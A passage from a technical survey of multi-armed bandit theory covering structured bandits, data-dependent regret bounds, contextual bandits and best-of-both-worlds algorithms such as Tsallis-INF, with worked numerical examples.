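| Arm | Vector | Mean reward | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| C | (1 − ε, sε) | 1 − ε | ε |

Arm A is best, and playing it reveals the first coordinate of θ but nothing about the second, y. If y were above 1/s, C would be better than A, so the learner has to rule that out.

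Playing arm B measures y directly. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, each play of B provides evidence of 1/(2s²) against the value y = 1/s, so 2s² ln T plays are enough, and each adds regret 1. Playing arm C measures y scaled by the small factor sε. Each play of C provides evidence of ε²/2 and adds regret ε, so the learner needs 2 ln T/ε² plays, for a total regret of 2 ln T/ε. With s = 2 and ε = 0.01, the regret is 8 ln T using B and 200 ln T without it, so removing B, the worst arm, multiplies the regret by 25.

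The best possible constant for a structured problem is the solution of an optimisation problem. Let γ(a) be the number of plays of arm a, divided by ln T. The learner should

minimise Σ_a γ(a)Δ(a) subject to Σ_a γ(a)·KL_a(ν, ν′) ≥ 1 for every rival ν′.

Here ν is the true environment. A rival ν′ is an environment in the known class in which a different arm is best but ν's best arm behaves exactly as it does in ν, so playing that arm cannot distinguish the two. KL_a(ν, ν′) is the evidence that one play of arm a provides against the rival. Every consistent learner has regret of at least c(ν) ln T to leading order, where c(ν) is the minimum. When the arms are unrelated and Gaussian, the solution is γ(a) = 2/Δ(a)², which gives the Lai–Robbins bound again.

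Optimistic algorithms do not solve this problem. They keep a set of plausible values of θ and play the arm with the highest reward under any of them. In the usual constructions, the squared radius of this set is r ln T for some constant r. After about 4r ln T plays of B, every plausible θ gives B a reward below 1. A's optimistic reward is at least 1 as long as the true θ is in the set, so the algorithm stops playing B. Lattimore and Szepesvári choose s = 8r, for which the ideal number of plays of B is 128r² ln T. The optimistic algorithm plays B far fewer times and has to get the remaining information from C, so its regret is at least of order ln T/ε. The ratio of its regret to the optimal regret grows without limit as ε shrinks.

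Thompson sampling has the same weakness, because after on the order of ln T plays, B almost never looks best in a random draw. Both methods choose an arm based on its own chance of being best and ignore what it reveals about other arms. Their worst-case bounds for linear bandits are still close to optimal, so a worst-case analysis does not show the problem.

Lattimore and Szepesvári also give an algorithm that attains the optimal constant. It explores briefly, solves the optimisation problem with the estimated gaps, and follows the solution. If the estimates later move too much, it discards its data and runs UCB. They call the algorithm "extraordinarily naive". More practical methods followed. In simulations on the three-arm example with s = 2, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that its algorithms did much better than linear versions of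 UCB and Thompson sampling. The best of them was comparable to information-directed sampling, an asymptotically optimal method that weighs regret against information gained. The new algorithms make a rough form of the same trade-off by comparing each arm's squared estimated gap with the uncertainty of its estimate.

### Pessimism, and a defence of optimism

*Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020) studies the case in which the learner has a finite list of candidate environments. Earlier asymptotically optimal algorithms played the arms that would be informative if the best-fitting candidate were true. If that candidate is wrong, these algorithms can get stuck, because those arms may never reveal the error. The usual remedy is forced sampling, in which the learner keeps playing every arm at some slowly growing rate, but this adds a lot of regret when there are many arms.

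Jun and Zhang's algorithm, CROP, plays an arm if it is the best arm under every candidate that still fits the data. Otherwise, it considers the most pessimistic candidates, those whose best arm has the lowest mean reward, and picks the one that fits the data best. It then plays the arms that would be informative if that candidate were true. The optimal plays for a candidate are designed to rule out rivals with higher best rewards, so they eliminate the more optimistic candidates if the pessimistic one is true. If it is false, they tend to eliminate it instead. Backup rules cover the cases where this reasoning fails. The regret is within a constant factor of c(ν) ln T, plus a term of order ln ln T and a constant. Jun and Zhang prove that a ln ln T term is unavoidable in some problems.

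Their main example has many ordinary arms with nearly equal rewards and a few poor arms whose rewards encode the best arm's number in binary. With 1,024 ordinary arms, there are ten of these "cheating" arms. If a binary 1 corresponds to a reward of 1/2 and the gap between ordinary arms is 1/32, learning the code incurs regret on the order of 40 ln T. The regret bound for an optimistic algorithm, which never uses the code, is on the order of 33,000 ln T.

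The same paper also defends optimism at short horizons. Consider an oracle that knows the true environment and plays the informative arms in the asymptotically optimal proportions. In the three-arm example with s = 2 and ε = 0.01, the oracle loses about 55 in the first 1,000 rounds by playing B. A learner that never plays B loses at most 10 over the same rounds, even if it always plays C. The oracle is certain to do better only after about 7,000 rounds. This takes longer for larger s, and for any given T, some choice of s and ε makes the oracle's regret proportional to T. Attaining the best asymptotic constant can therefore ruin the worst-case guarantee. Jun and Zhang cite an experiment in which an asymptotically optimal algorithm did worse than an optimistic one for about the first 2,000 rounds. They show how to achieve the better of the two rates in the cheating-code problem, but leave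 the general case open.

### When regret stays bounded for ever

Some structured problems have no rivals. The optimisation problem then has no constraints, so c(ν) is zero, and regret can stay below a fixed number however long the learner runs. This is consistent with Lai and Robbins, whose bound assumes that any bad arm could be the best without changing what the learner sees from the others.

*Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* (Lattimore and Munos, 2014) gives the example of a company that decides each week whether to buy a new form of advertising. The company knows its profit without the advertising, which we can set to zero, but not the average return θ that the advertising adds.

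If θ is positive, the company should advertise, and each week of advertising provides more data on θ. The company has no reason to check the alternative, because it already knows its value. Regret stays at most of order (1/θ) ln(1/θ) for small θ. If θ is negative, the company should not advertise, but it learns nothing about θ when it doesn't. It has to keep testing the advertising occasionally in case its early results were unlucky, and its regret is of order ln T/|θ|.

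The general condition is that knowing the best arm's mean to within some fixed margin is enough to identify it as the best. Lattimore and Munos's algorithm, UCB-S, keeps every model consistent with all the arms' confidence intervals and acts optimistically within that set. It plays bad arms only a logarithmic number of times, so it plays the best arm in most rounds and that arm's interval keeps shrinking. Once the interval is narrower than the margin, the same arm is best in all the remaining models. After that, the algorithm plays a suboptimal arm only when a confidence interval fails, and the probabilities of these failures have a finite sum over all future rounds.

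Lattimore and Munos also prove that the asymmetry in the advertising example is unavoidable. Any learner whose regret stays finite when advertising is profitable must have logarithmic regret when it is not. In some intermediate problems, UCB-S has logarithmic regret but a more cautious algorithm keeps regret finite. In these problems, a rarely tried arm always looks best under some model that still fits the data, however much data the learner has on the true best arm. UCB-S is optimistic, so it keeps testing the rarely tried arm.

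Forced sampling rules out bounded regret because it plays bad arms an unlimited number of times. CROP does not use it, so its regret stays bounded whenever the true environment has no rivals. These guarantees depend on the assumed structure being correct. If the company's profit without advertising falls while it is advertising every week, the company will not see the change and will keep comparing θ with the old figure.

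## Bounds that depend on the size and variation of the losses

First-order, second-order and path-length bounds hold for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, whereas gap-based bounds assume that the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions. They replace T in the worst-case rate √(KT) with a quantity computed from the loss sequence. As with Exp3, they average only over the learner's random choices, and most assume an oblivious adversary.

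### Three measures of an easy sequence

First-order bounds use the total loss of the best arm,

L* = min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a),

which is at most T. Second-order bounds use the distance of the losses from their averages. The usual measure is the quadratic variation

Q = Σ_t Σ_a (ℓ_t(a) − μ_T(a))²,

where μ_T(a) is arm a's average loss over all T rounds. Q is at most KT/4. Path-length bounds use the change from one round to the next,

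V = Σ_{t≥2} max_a |ℓ_t(a) − ℓ_{t−1}(a)|,

which is at most T − 1. Here are three sequences with two arms and eight rounds, for which the largest possible values of L*, Q and V are 8, 4 and 7.

| Losses of arm 1 | Losses of arm 2 | L* | Q | V |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.8 in every round | 0.9 in every round | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

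In the top sequence, only L* is small, because arm 1 never has a loss while arm 2's loss keeps changing. The middle sequence is the earlier example of constant losses, where only L* is large. In the bottom sequence, the arms swap losses once. If that swap came halfway through a million rounds, L* and Q would both be 500,000 and V would still be 1.

### Follow-the-regularised-leader

One family of algorithms yields all three kinds of bound. Follow-the-regularised-leader keeps an estimate L̂(a) of each arm's total loss and, in each round, chooses the probabilities p that minimise

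Σ_a p(a) L̂(a) + ψ(p)/η.

The first term favours the arm with the lowest estimate. The regulariser ψ is a convex function that is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so it keeps the learner from committing to one arm too early. A smaller learning rate η gives the regulariser more weight.

Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, list the common choices. Taking ψ(p) = Σ p(a) ln p(a) gives Exp3, and −2Σ√p(a) gives INF with exponent q = 2. The log barrier, ψ(p) = −Σ ln p(a), goes to infinity as any probability approaches zero. It leads to

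p(a) = 1/(η(L̂(a) − C)),

which is the INF formula with q = 1. The log barrier keeps the most probability on arms with poor records. Suppose there are two arms and η times the difference between their estimates is 10. Exp3 then plays the worse arm with probability 0.005%, INF with probability 0.8% and the log barrier with probability 9%.

### Deriving a first-order bound

The regret of follow-the-regularised-leader has two main parts, a penalty for starting without a preference and a stability cost for reacting to noisy estimates.

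The proof compares the learner with a distribution over the arms, and the penalty is the value of ψ/η at that distribution minus its value at the uniform one. For the log barrier, the penalty is infinite if the comparison distribution puts all its probability on the best arm. The proof therefore gives each of the other arms probability 1/T, which adds at most K to the regret and makes the penalty at most about (K ln T)/η.

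In each round, the stability cost is at most η/2 times the squared loss estimate of the arm played, divided by the curvature of ψ at that arm's probability p. The estimate is ℓ_t(a_t)/p, and the curvature of the log barrier is 1/p², so the probabilities cancel:

(η/2) · (ℓ_t(a_t)/p)² · p² = (η/2) ℓ_t(a_t)² ≤ (η/2) ℓ_t(a_t).

The total stability term is therefore at most half the learning rate η times the learner's own loss. For Exp3 the curvature is only 1/p, and the average stability term in a round is (η/2) Σ_a ℓ_t(a)². This sum includes the losses of arms that Exp3 almost never plays, so it can be large even when the learner's own loss is small.

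If R is the pseudo-regret, the learner's expected total loss is L* + R. Together,

R ≤ K + K ln T/η + (η/2)(L* + R).

The best η makes the last two terms equal to √(2K ln T · (L* + R)). R now appears on both sides, and solving the quadratic inequality gives

R ≤ √(2K L* ln T) + a term of order K ln T.

This choice of η depends on L* + R, which the learner does not know in advance. The learner can instead adjust η using its observed losses, which determine the stability term. Pogodin and Lattimore lower η as these losses accumulate. *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits* (Wei and Luo, 2018) halves η and restarts whenever an observable version of the stability term exceeds the penalty. Both methods keep the rate √(K L* ln T) without knowing L*.

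In the running example of ten arms and a million rounds, if L* is 10,000, then √(K L*) is about 316, compared with 3,160 for √(KT). The logarithm removes much of this gain, since √(K L* ln T) is about 1,180. When L* is close to T, the log-barrier bound is worse than INF's. Pogodin and Lattimore avoid this by adding a small amount of log barrier to INF's regulariser, which gives both a first-order bound and a worst-case bound of order √(KT). *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...* (Zhang, 2026) attains √(K L*) without the logarithm.

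First-order bounds also depend on what counts as a loss. An L* of 10,000 means the best headline fails with only 1% of visitors. If its click rate is 12% and every visit without a click counts as a loss of 1, L* is 880,000 and √(K L*) is about 2,970, which is hardly an improvement. A bound in terms of the best arm's total reward would give √(10 × 120,000), or about 1,100. Pogodin and Lattimore cite a 2010 result of this kind by Audibert and Bubeck, whose algorithm needs the best total reward as an input.

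The log-barrier algorithm with ordinary importance weighting comes from Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, who state its guarantee in a different form. Setting η = 2ε in the inequality above and rearranging gives

(1 − ε) × (learner's expected loss) ≤ L* + K + K ln T/(2ε).

The learner's loss is within a factor of 1/(1 − ε) of the best arm's, plus a term that grows logarithmically with T. When all the players in certain repeated games use algorithms with this guarantee, their average total loss approaches a near-optimal level at a rate of about 1/T, compared with 1/√T under ordinary regret bounds. Foster and colleagues note that Exp3 does not seem to have this guarantee.

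### Predicting the next loss

A first-order bound is no help when every arm has large but steady losses, as in the middle row of the table. An optimistic update handles this case by giving the learner a prediction m_t(a) of each arm's next loss. It adds the prediction to L̂(a) before choosing the probabilities, and then estimates the loss as

m_t(a) + (ℓ_t(a) − m_t(a))/p_t(a)

for the arm it played and m_t(a) for the others. These estimates are correct on average however bad the predictions are, but good predictions make them much less noisy. In the earlier Exp3 example, where an arm with a loss of 0.6 had a probability of 0.05, the estimate was either 0 or 12. With a prediction of 0.5, it is 2.5 one time in twenty and 0.5 otherwise.

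With the log barrier, the stability cost now depends on the squared prediction error, and Wei and Luo obtain a bound of about

K ln T/η + 3η Σ_t (ℓ_t(a_t) − m_t(a_t))².

Predicting each arm's average loss leads to second-order bounds. A bandit learner does not observe most of the losses in that average, so Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale proposed in 2011 that it estimate the averages by occasionally playing a random arm, with a probability that falls roughly as K/t. Their regret bound was of order K²√(Q ln T). In 2017 Sébastien Bubeck, Michael Cohen and Yuanzhi Li reduced the main term to √Q, up to logarithms. Wei and Luo's bound depends only on the variation of the best arm, Q*, and is √(K Q*), again up to logarithms and an additive term. In the top row of the table, Q* is zero although Q is not. Their learner adds a correction to its loss estimates that penalises arms with large prediction errors,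 but setting its learning rate requires knowing Q*.

Predicting that an arm will repeat its last observed loss leads to path-length bounds. The prediction error is at most the sum of the absolute changes in the arm's loss since the learner last played it. The intervals between plays of an arm do not overlap, so its errors after the first play add up to at most the total change in its loss. Since each error is at most 1, the same bound holds for the squared errors. If V₁ is the sum of these total changes over all arms, the regret is at most of order √(K V₁ ln T), plus a term of order K ln T.

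V₁ can be K times as large as V when the losses of all the arms change together. *Improved Path-length Regret Bounds for Bandits* (Bubeck, Li and colleagues, 2019) replaces V₁ with V in the bound by modifying the algorithm. The modified algorithm uses the last observed loss as the prediction for every arm, and shifts a little probability towards the arm just played, especially if its loss was low. The common prediction can be far off when the learner switches between arms with different losses. In the analysis, the shift in probability offsets the effect of this error, leaving only the change in the loss of the arm just played.

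The same paper shows that an adaptive adversary can force regret of order √(K V₁). After each round, the adversary redraws the loss of the arm the learner just played and keeps the other losses fixed. Only one loss changes per round, so V₁ is at most about T, but the learner sees a new random loss each time and has regret of order √(KT). An oblivious adversary cannot do this because it does not know which arm the learner will play. Against such an adversary, Bubeck and colleagues obtain a regret bound of K^(1/3)·√T when V₁ = T, up to logarithmic factors.

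If the losses drift in small steps, squaring the steps before adding them up gives a much smaller number. Suppose the largest change in each of a million rounds is 0.001. V is then about 1,000, but the sum of the squared changes, V_sq, is about 1. Steinhardt and Liang obtained bounds in terms of squared changes for full feedback in 2014, but whether a bandit learner could match them remained open until Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Second-Order Path-Length Guarantee for Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved a bound of order

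√(K ln(KT) · (1 + V_sq)) + K ln(KT).

Bubeck and colleagues had already published the algorithm. Their proof bounded the effect of favouring the last arm by the absolute changes in its loss, while the new proof keeps the sign of this effect and shows that most of it cancels. In the drifting example with ten arms, the square-root term is about 18, so the additive term of about 160 dominates. The main term of the bound in V is about 370. These figures leave out constants and assume that the learner is given V_sq. A modified algorithm works without V_sq, but the main term of its bound is larger by a factor of about √(ln T).

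Li and colleagues extend first-order, second-order and path-length bounds to Markov decision processes with known transitions.

### Matching lower bounds

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove that first-order bounds are close to the best possible. For any α between roughly (ln T)/T and 1/2, every learner has regret of at least √(αKT)/27 on some sequence whose L* is at most αT. The proof resembles the one for √(KT), but the coins have a loss probability near α instead of 1/2. Their variance is about α, so differences between arms are easier to detect. The adversary therefore has to shrink the gap to about √(αK/T), which gives regret of about √(αKT) over T rounds.

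The same construction gives a lower bound of √Q/25 for sequences with quadratic variation at most Q, if Q is not too small. Like the √(KT) bound, these bounds describe the worst case, but over a smaller class of sequences. A particular sequence with L* = 10,000 may be much easier than the worst case, for example because one arm is far better than the rest.

For path length, the adversary can use the hard coin-flip environment for the first n rounds and set every loss to zero afterwards. V and V_sq are then at most n, and the regret is of order √(Kn).

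### Two kinds of regularity that bandit feedback hides

Some regularities that help a learner with full feedback do not help a bandit learner in the worst case. One is that the same arm is best in every round. Another is a small effective range, which *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice* (2018) defines as the smallest ε such that, in every round, the losses of any two arms differ by at most ε.

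With full feedback, an algorithm published in 2007 by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yishay Mansour and Gilles Stoltz has smaller regret bounds when one arm is always best or when the effective range of the losses is small. Adding the same number to every arm's loss in a round does not change the algorithm's choices. When one arm is always best, the analysis can therefore subtract that arm's loss from all the losses in each round. This makes L* zero, so a first-order bound gives regret of order ln K, regardless of the number of rounds. If the effective range is ε, the algorithm's regret is at most about 2ε√(T ln K).

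Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee either result. Their counterexample is the √(KT) environment described earlier, in which all arms share one random number per round and the same arm is always best. Its effective range is about 0.22√(K/T). With ten arms, the full-feedback bound for this range is about 2 at any horizon.

The subtraction fails because the learner sees only the played arm's loss. It cannot tell whether a loss of 0.4 means that the arm is good or that every arm did well in that round. Importance weighting does not help either, because adding 0.5 to every loss raises the played arm's estimate by 0.5/p, where p is the probability of playing that arm, and leaves the other estimates at zero. For the same reason, a small effective range does not help. In the example with ten arms and a million rounds, the shared number has a standard deviation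 of about 0.21, more than 300 times the largest difference between arms, so the learner must play each arm many times to average out the noise. This result is consistent with the earlier bounds because L*, Q and V are all large in this environment.

*Bandit Regret Scaling with the Effective Loss Range* (Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir, 2017) shows that regret can again scale with ε if, before each round, the learner receives an estimate of every arm's loss that is accurate to within ε. The learner can then subtract a common baseline from the losses and skip any arm that cannot be the best in that round. This gives regret of order ε√(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

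They also study a learner that sees the loss of one extra arm after each round and can use it to remove the shared noise. If that arm is arbitrary and all the losses lie within ε of each other, their bound implies regret of order √(T + ε²KT), up to logarithmic factors. If the extra arm is always the one with the lowest loss, the standalone T term disappears and the rate is again ε√(KT).

### First-order bounds for contextual bandits

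In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before each action, such as a visitor's location and reading history. Regret compares the learner's loss with that of the best policy in a given class, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each context. For N policies, K actions and T rounds, the worst-case rate is √(KT ln N). A first-order bound would replace T with the total loss L* of the best policy.

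Alekh Agarwal and colleagues asked in 2017 whether any algorithm could achieve this, and whether an efficient one could. In *Make the Minority Great Again*, Allen-Zhu, Bubeck and Li (2018) answered the first question with an algorithm called MYGA, which works even when the losses are adversarial but is too slow for large policy classes.

An efficient algorithm called FastCB followed from Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*. It requires a stronger assumption, called realizability: the learner has a class F of functions that predict losses from contexts and actions, and one of them gives the true mean loss in every round. If F is finite, the regret is of order

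√(K L* ln|F|) + K ln|F|.

FastCB fits its predictions by minimising logarithmic loss. Squared error is the same for predicting 0.02 when the true rate is 0.01 as for predicting 0.51 when the true rate is 0.50. The first mistake adds about 16 times as much expected logarithmic loss as the second. This matters because errors near zero determine whether the learner finds a policy with very low loss. Foster and Krishnamurthy prove that least squares can fail to give a first-order bound with only two contexts, two actions and two candidate functions, even under full feedback.

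The algorithm also explores less when the predicted losses are small. If ŷ(a) is the predicted loss of action a and b is the action with the lowest prediction, FastCB plays each other action with probability

ŷ(b)/(K ŷ(b) + γ(ŷ(a) − ŷ(b))),

where γ is a tuning parameter. With ten actions and γ = 1,000, an action that looks 0.1 worse than the best gets a probability of about 0.5% when ŷ(b) is 0.5, and 0.01% when ŷ(b) is 0.01. In the 2021 experiments, FastCB usually did better than SquareCB, its counterpart based on squared error, and most of the improvement came from the logarithmic loss.

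FastCB is efficient only if the regression problem is easy to solve. Foster and Krishnamurthy note that it does not formally settle the question posed by Agarwal and colleagues, who asked for an algorithm that relies on a classification routine instead. FastCB also assumes that the relation between contexts and mean losses stays fixed, though the contexts themselves may be adversarial. *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) allows this relation to change from round to round if the losses are always linear functions of the context. Up to logarithmic factors, its first-order bound grows as √L* and its second-order bound grows as the square root of a measure of the variance of the learner's own losses.

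## Algorithms that are near-optimal in both stochastic and adversarial environments

When losses come from fixed distributions, L* and Q usually grow in proportion to T, so first- and second-order bounds still grow as √T. UCB's regret grows only as log T in that case, but it can grow linearly when the losses are not random. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has near-optimal regret in both cases without prior information about which one applies.

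*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) gave the first algorithm that is near-optimal in both stochastic and adversarial environments. Such an algorithm is hard to design because an adversary can imitate random losses for a while. A learner that quickly commits to the arm that looks best does well if the losses really are random, but an adversary can make that arm worse once the learner has stopped checking the others.

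### Testing for randomness and switching

The SAO algorithm initially assumes that the losses are random and keeps testing that assumption. In the simplified version for two arms, it picks each arm with probability 1/2 until their estimated average losses differ by more than a threshold of order log T/√t. If this takes τ rounds, SAO then plays the arm that looks worse with probability τ/(2t) in round t, and otherwise plays the one that looks better. For τ = 10,000, that probability is 5% in round 100,000 and 0.5% in round 1,000,000.

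These later checks add up to about ½τ ln(T/τ) plays. With random losses, τ is of order (log T)²/Δ², so the regret is of order (log T)³/Δ.

After each round, SAO tests whether the difference between the arms is still about as large as it was at the end of the exploration phase. For each arm, it also compares the plain average loss over the rounds in which SAO played that arm with an importance-weighted estimate of the arm's average loss over all rounds. With random losses, both averages estimate the same mean. Against an adversary, close agreement between them limits the regret, because the plain averages determine what SAO has lost and the weighted averages determine what it could have lost. If any test fails, SAO runs Exp3.P for the rest of the game.

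SAO's tests must be strict enough to stop an adversary from causing much regret undetected, but loose enough that random losses rarely fail them, even though SAO has little data on the arm it seldom plays. Bubeck and Slivkins found it surprising that the same tests could do both, and they called the algorithm a proof of concept. With K arms and a smallest gap of Δ, SAO's regret is of order (K/Δ)(log T)² log K in the stochastic regime and √(KT)(log T)^(3/2) log K in the adversarial one.

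Auer and Chiang (2016) refined the design in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*. Their algorithm, SAPO, has stochastic regret of order Σ log T/Δ and, for a fixed number of arms, adversarial regret of order √(T log T). Like SAO, it cannot switch back after a false alarm, so it needs T as an input to make false alarms unlikely over the whole run.

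### Adding exploration to Exp3

The alternative is to start from an adversarial algorithm and make it explore less when the data are easy. EXP3++, which Yevgeny Seldin and Aleksandrs Slivkins introduced in 2014, uses slack in the analysis of Exp3 that lets the learner give each arm an extra probability of up to ½√(ln K/(tK)) in round t. Over K arms and T rounds, this adds at most √(KT ln K) plays. The adversarial regret therefore stays below 4√(KT ln K), however the learner sets these probabilities within that limit.

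*An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (Seldin and Lugosi, 2017) uses extra exploration to estimate the gaps. The estimate Δ̂ for an arm is the lower end of its confidence interval minus the smallest upper end among all the arms. The extra probability of playing the arm is 256 ln t/(tΔ̂²), capped at the maximum allowed. After an initial period, Δ̂ is between half the true gap and the true gap with high probability. Summing ln t/t over the rounds gives about ½(ln T)², so the stochastic regret is of order Σ (log T)²/Δ, plus terms of order K/Δ³ up to logarithms. The 2014 version's bound had a third power of log T and an additive constant of order Δe^(1/Δ²), which is about 10⁴² for a gap of 0.1.

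Even the improved rate applies only to very long runs. With ten arms and gaps of 0.1, the formula 256 ln t/(tΔ²) drops below the allowance only after about ten trillion rounds.

### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed the remaining logarithmic factors with an algorithm that neither runs tests nor estimates gaps. It is INF with exponent q = 2 and a learning rate that falls over time. As a form of follow-the-regularised-leader, it has the regulariser

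ψ(p) = −2 Σ_a √p(a),

which is Tsallis entropy with power 1/2, up to sign and scaling. With the learning rate η_t = 1/√t, the algorithm chooses the probabilities in round t that minimise

Σ_a p(a) L̂_{t−1}(a) − 2√t Σ_a √p(a).

The solution is

p_t(a) = t/(L̂_{t−1}(a) − C)²,

where C is the normalising constant of the INF formula. Newton's method finds it in a few steps. The learner then draws an arm, observes its loss and updates L̂ by importance weighting. It does not need to know T.

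In the stochastic regime, an arm with gap Δ falls behind the best arm by about Δt after t rounds, so the algorithm plays it with probability about t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about (ln T)/Δ² plays, which matches the order of the Lai–Robbins lower bound.

A second version reduces the noise by using the prediction-based loss estimates from the previous section, with every loss predicted to be 1/2. It keeps the ordinary estimate for arms with a probability below 16/t and uses a learning rate of 2/√t.

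The ordinary version has adversarial regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1. The version with less noise has at most 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16. If one arm is the unique best, its stochastic regret is at most

Σ_a (ln T + 3)/Δ(a) + 28K ln T,

plus a few smaller terms. For losses with means near 1/2, the coefficient of ln T/Δ is twice the smallest possible.

This table compares three of the algorithms on the running example of ten arms and a million rounds, with nine gaps of 0.1. It leaves out constants.

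| Algorithm | Stochastic rate | Value | Adversarial rate | Value |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| SAO | (K/Δ)(log T)² log K | 44,000 | √(KT)(log T)^(3/2) log K | 374,000 |
| EXP3++ | Σ (log T)²/Δ | 17,200 | √(KT log K) | 4,800 |
| Tsallis-INF | Σ log T/Δ | 1,240 | √(KT) | 3,160 |

With constants included, the less noisy version of Tsallis-INF has a regret bound of about 5,400 in the stochastic case of this example and about 7,700 in the adversarial case. The term 28K ln T accounts for 3,900 of the stochastic bound, so the theorem's guarantee is only modestly better for random data at this horizon.

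### The self-bounding proof

The proof for the ordinary version begins with the same two costs as the first-order bound. The curvature of ψ is now 1/(2p^(3/2)), so an arm with probability p has an average stability cost of

p · (η/2) · (ℓ/p)² · 2p^(3/2) = ηℓ²√p ≤ √(p/t).

The penalty arises because the weight on the regulariser grows by about 1/(2√t) per round. Multiplying this increase by the difference in ψ between the best arm and the current probabilities gives (Σ_a √p(a) − 1)/√t.

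The sum Σ_a √p(a) is at most √K, so each of the two terms in the regret bound is at most √(K/t) in round t. Over T rounds, the two terms add up to at most 4√(KT).

For a logarithmic bound, the best arm has to drop out of both sums, because its probability is close to 1 and 1/√t per round adds up to 2√T. In the penalty, its term cancels against the −1. In the stability cost, the analysis can shift all of a round's loss estimates by the same amount, because only their differences affect the probabilities. This reduces an arm's cost to about √(p/t) · (1 − p). For the best arm, 1 − p is the total probability of the bad arms, so its cost is at most another sum over them. Writing R for the pseudo-regret and p_t(a) for the average probability of arm a in round t, we get

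R ≤ B Σ_t Σ_{bad a} √(p_t(a)/t) + a term of order log T,

where B = 3 is large enough. In the stochastic regime we also know the regret exactly:

R = Σ_t Σ_{bad a} Δ(a) p_t(a).

Now write R as 2R − R, using the upper bound for 2R and the exact expression for the R being subtracted. Apart from the logarithmic term, this gives

R ≤ Σ_t Σ_{bad a} [2B√(p_t(a)/t) − Δ(a) p_t(a)].

Whatever the value of p_t(a), the bracket is at most B²/(Δ(a)t), which it reaches at p = B²/(Δ(a)²t). Since Σ 1/t is at most 1 + ln T,

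R ≤ B²(1 + ln T) Σ_{bad a} 1/Δ(a) + a term of order log T.

A more careful calculation replaces B² = 9 with 4 in the leading term. The proof is called self-bounding because it bounds the regret in terms of the regret itself. The upper bound is large only if the algorithm keeps assigning a lot of probability to the bad arms, but in the stochastic regime the regret would then exceed the bound, which is impossible.

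The argument also avoids a difficulty that limited EXP3++. If the learner plays a bad arm with probability 1/(Δ²t), the standard deviation of the arm's estimated total loss is of order Δt. The difference the learner is trying to measure is of the same order, so standard concentration inequalities do not guarantee a reliable estimate of the gap.

The theorem assumes a unique best arm because its proof can remove only one arm from the stability term. According to Zhang, Shinji Ito showed in 2021 that Tsallis-INF keeps its logarithmic regret without this assumption.

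### Why the power is one half

Exp3, Tsallis-INF and log-barrier methods use regularisers from one family, based on Σ p(a)^α. Tsallis-INF uses α = 1/2, Exp3 is the limit as α approaches 1, and the log barrier is the limit as α approaches 0. Zimmert and Seldin show that every fixed α strictly between 0 and 1 gives worst-case regret of order √(KT) with a suitable learning rate, so the adversarial regime alone does not require α = 1/2.

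The stochastic regime does. With power α, a bad arm's probability is roughly (ηΔt)^(−1/(1−α)). For this to equal the ideal 1/(Δ²t), the learning rate must be

η = t^(−α) Δ^(1−2α).

The gap disappears from this formula only when α = 1/2. The learning rate is then 1/√t, which also suits the adversarial regime. With the log barrier, η would have to equal the gap, which is unknown and may differ between arms. Wei and Luo still obtained a logarithmic stochastic rate for a log-barrier algorithm by adjusting its learning rate as it runs. However, Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that the algorithm's constants are very large.

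### Between random and adversarial losses

The self-bounding proof uses only the formula for R, which holds whenever the gaps are fixed, even if the mean losses change over time. For example, if all headlines get more clicks at weekends but B's click rate is always two percentage points above A's, the same logarithmic bound applies. The means may even depend on the learner's past actions.

Arms' mean rewards can change while the gaps between them stay fixed in dueling bandits, where the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. Zimmert and Seldin use one copy of Tsallis-INF to choose each arm. An arm's chance of winning depends on its opponent, but the difference between two arms' chances is the same against every opponent. The means for each copy therefore change while the gaps stay fixed, and the total regret is logarithmic.

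Another intermediate case is random data that someone has partly corrupted, for example by generating fake clicks. Let C be the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's loss. Corruption can lower the regret by at most 2C, so

R ≥ Σ_t Σ_{bad a} Δ(a) p_t(a) − 2C.

The proof now subtracts only a fraction λ of this inequality. With S = Σ log T/Δ, the result is a bound of order S/λ + λC for any λ between 0 and 1. The best choice of λ gives

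R of order S + √(SC).

In the running example with gaps of 0.1, S is 1,240. If C is 10,000, the bound is about 4,800, ignoring constants. The best earlier bound, by Gupta and colleagues in 2019, includes a term KC, which is 100,000 here, the same regret as playing a wrong arm in every round. But the new bound is for regret on the corrupted losses. Regret on the original losses can be up to 2C, or 20,000, higher.

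*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightens the logarithmic factors in the regret bound without changing the algorithm. When there is little corruption, it replaces log T with the logarithm of (K − 1)T/(Σ 1/Δ)², which reduces the factor from about 14 to 7 in the example. As the corruption C grows towards KT/(Σ 1/Δ), about 110,000 here, the bound rises smoothly to the worst-case rate of √(KT).

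These bounds do not give logarithmic regret if C grows in proportion to T. The 2014 version of EXP3++ tolerates some corruption of this kind, as long as the corruption cannot reduce the gaps by more than half. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove the same for Tsallis-INF, and they withdrew an earlier proof because it contained an error.

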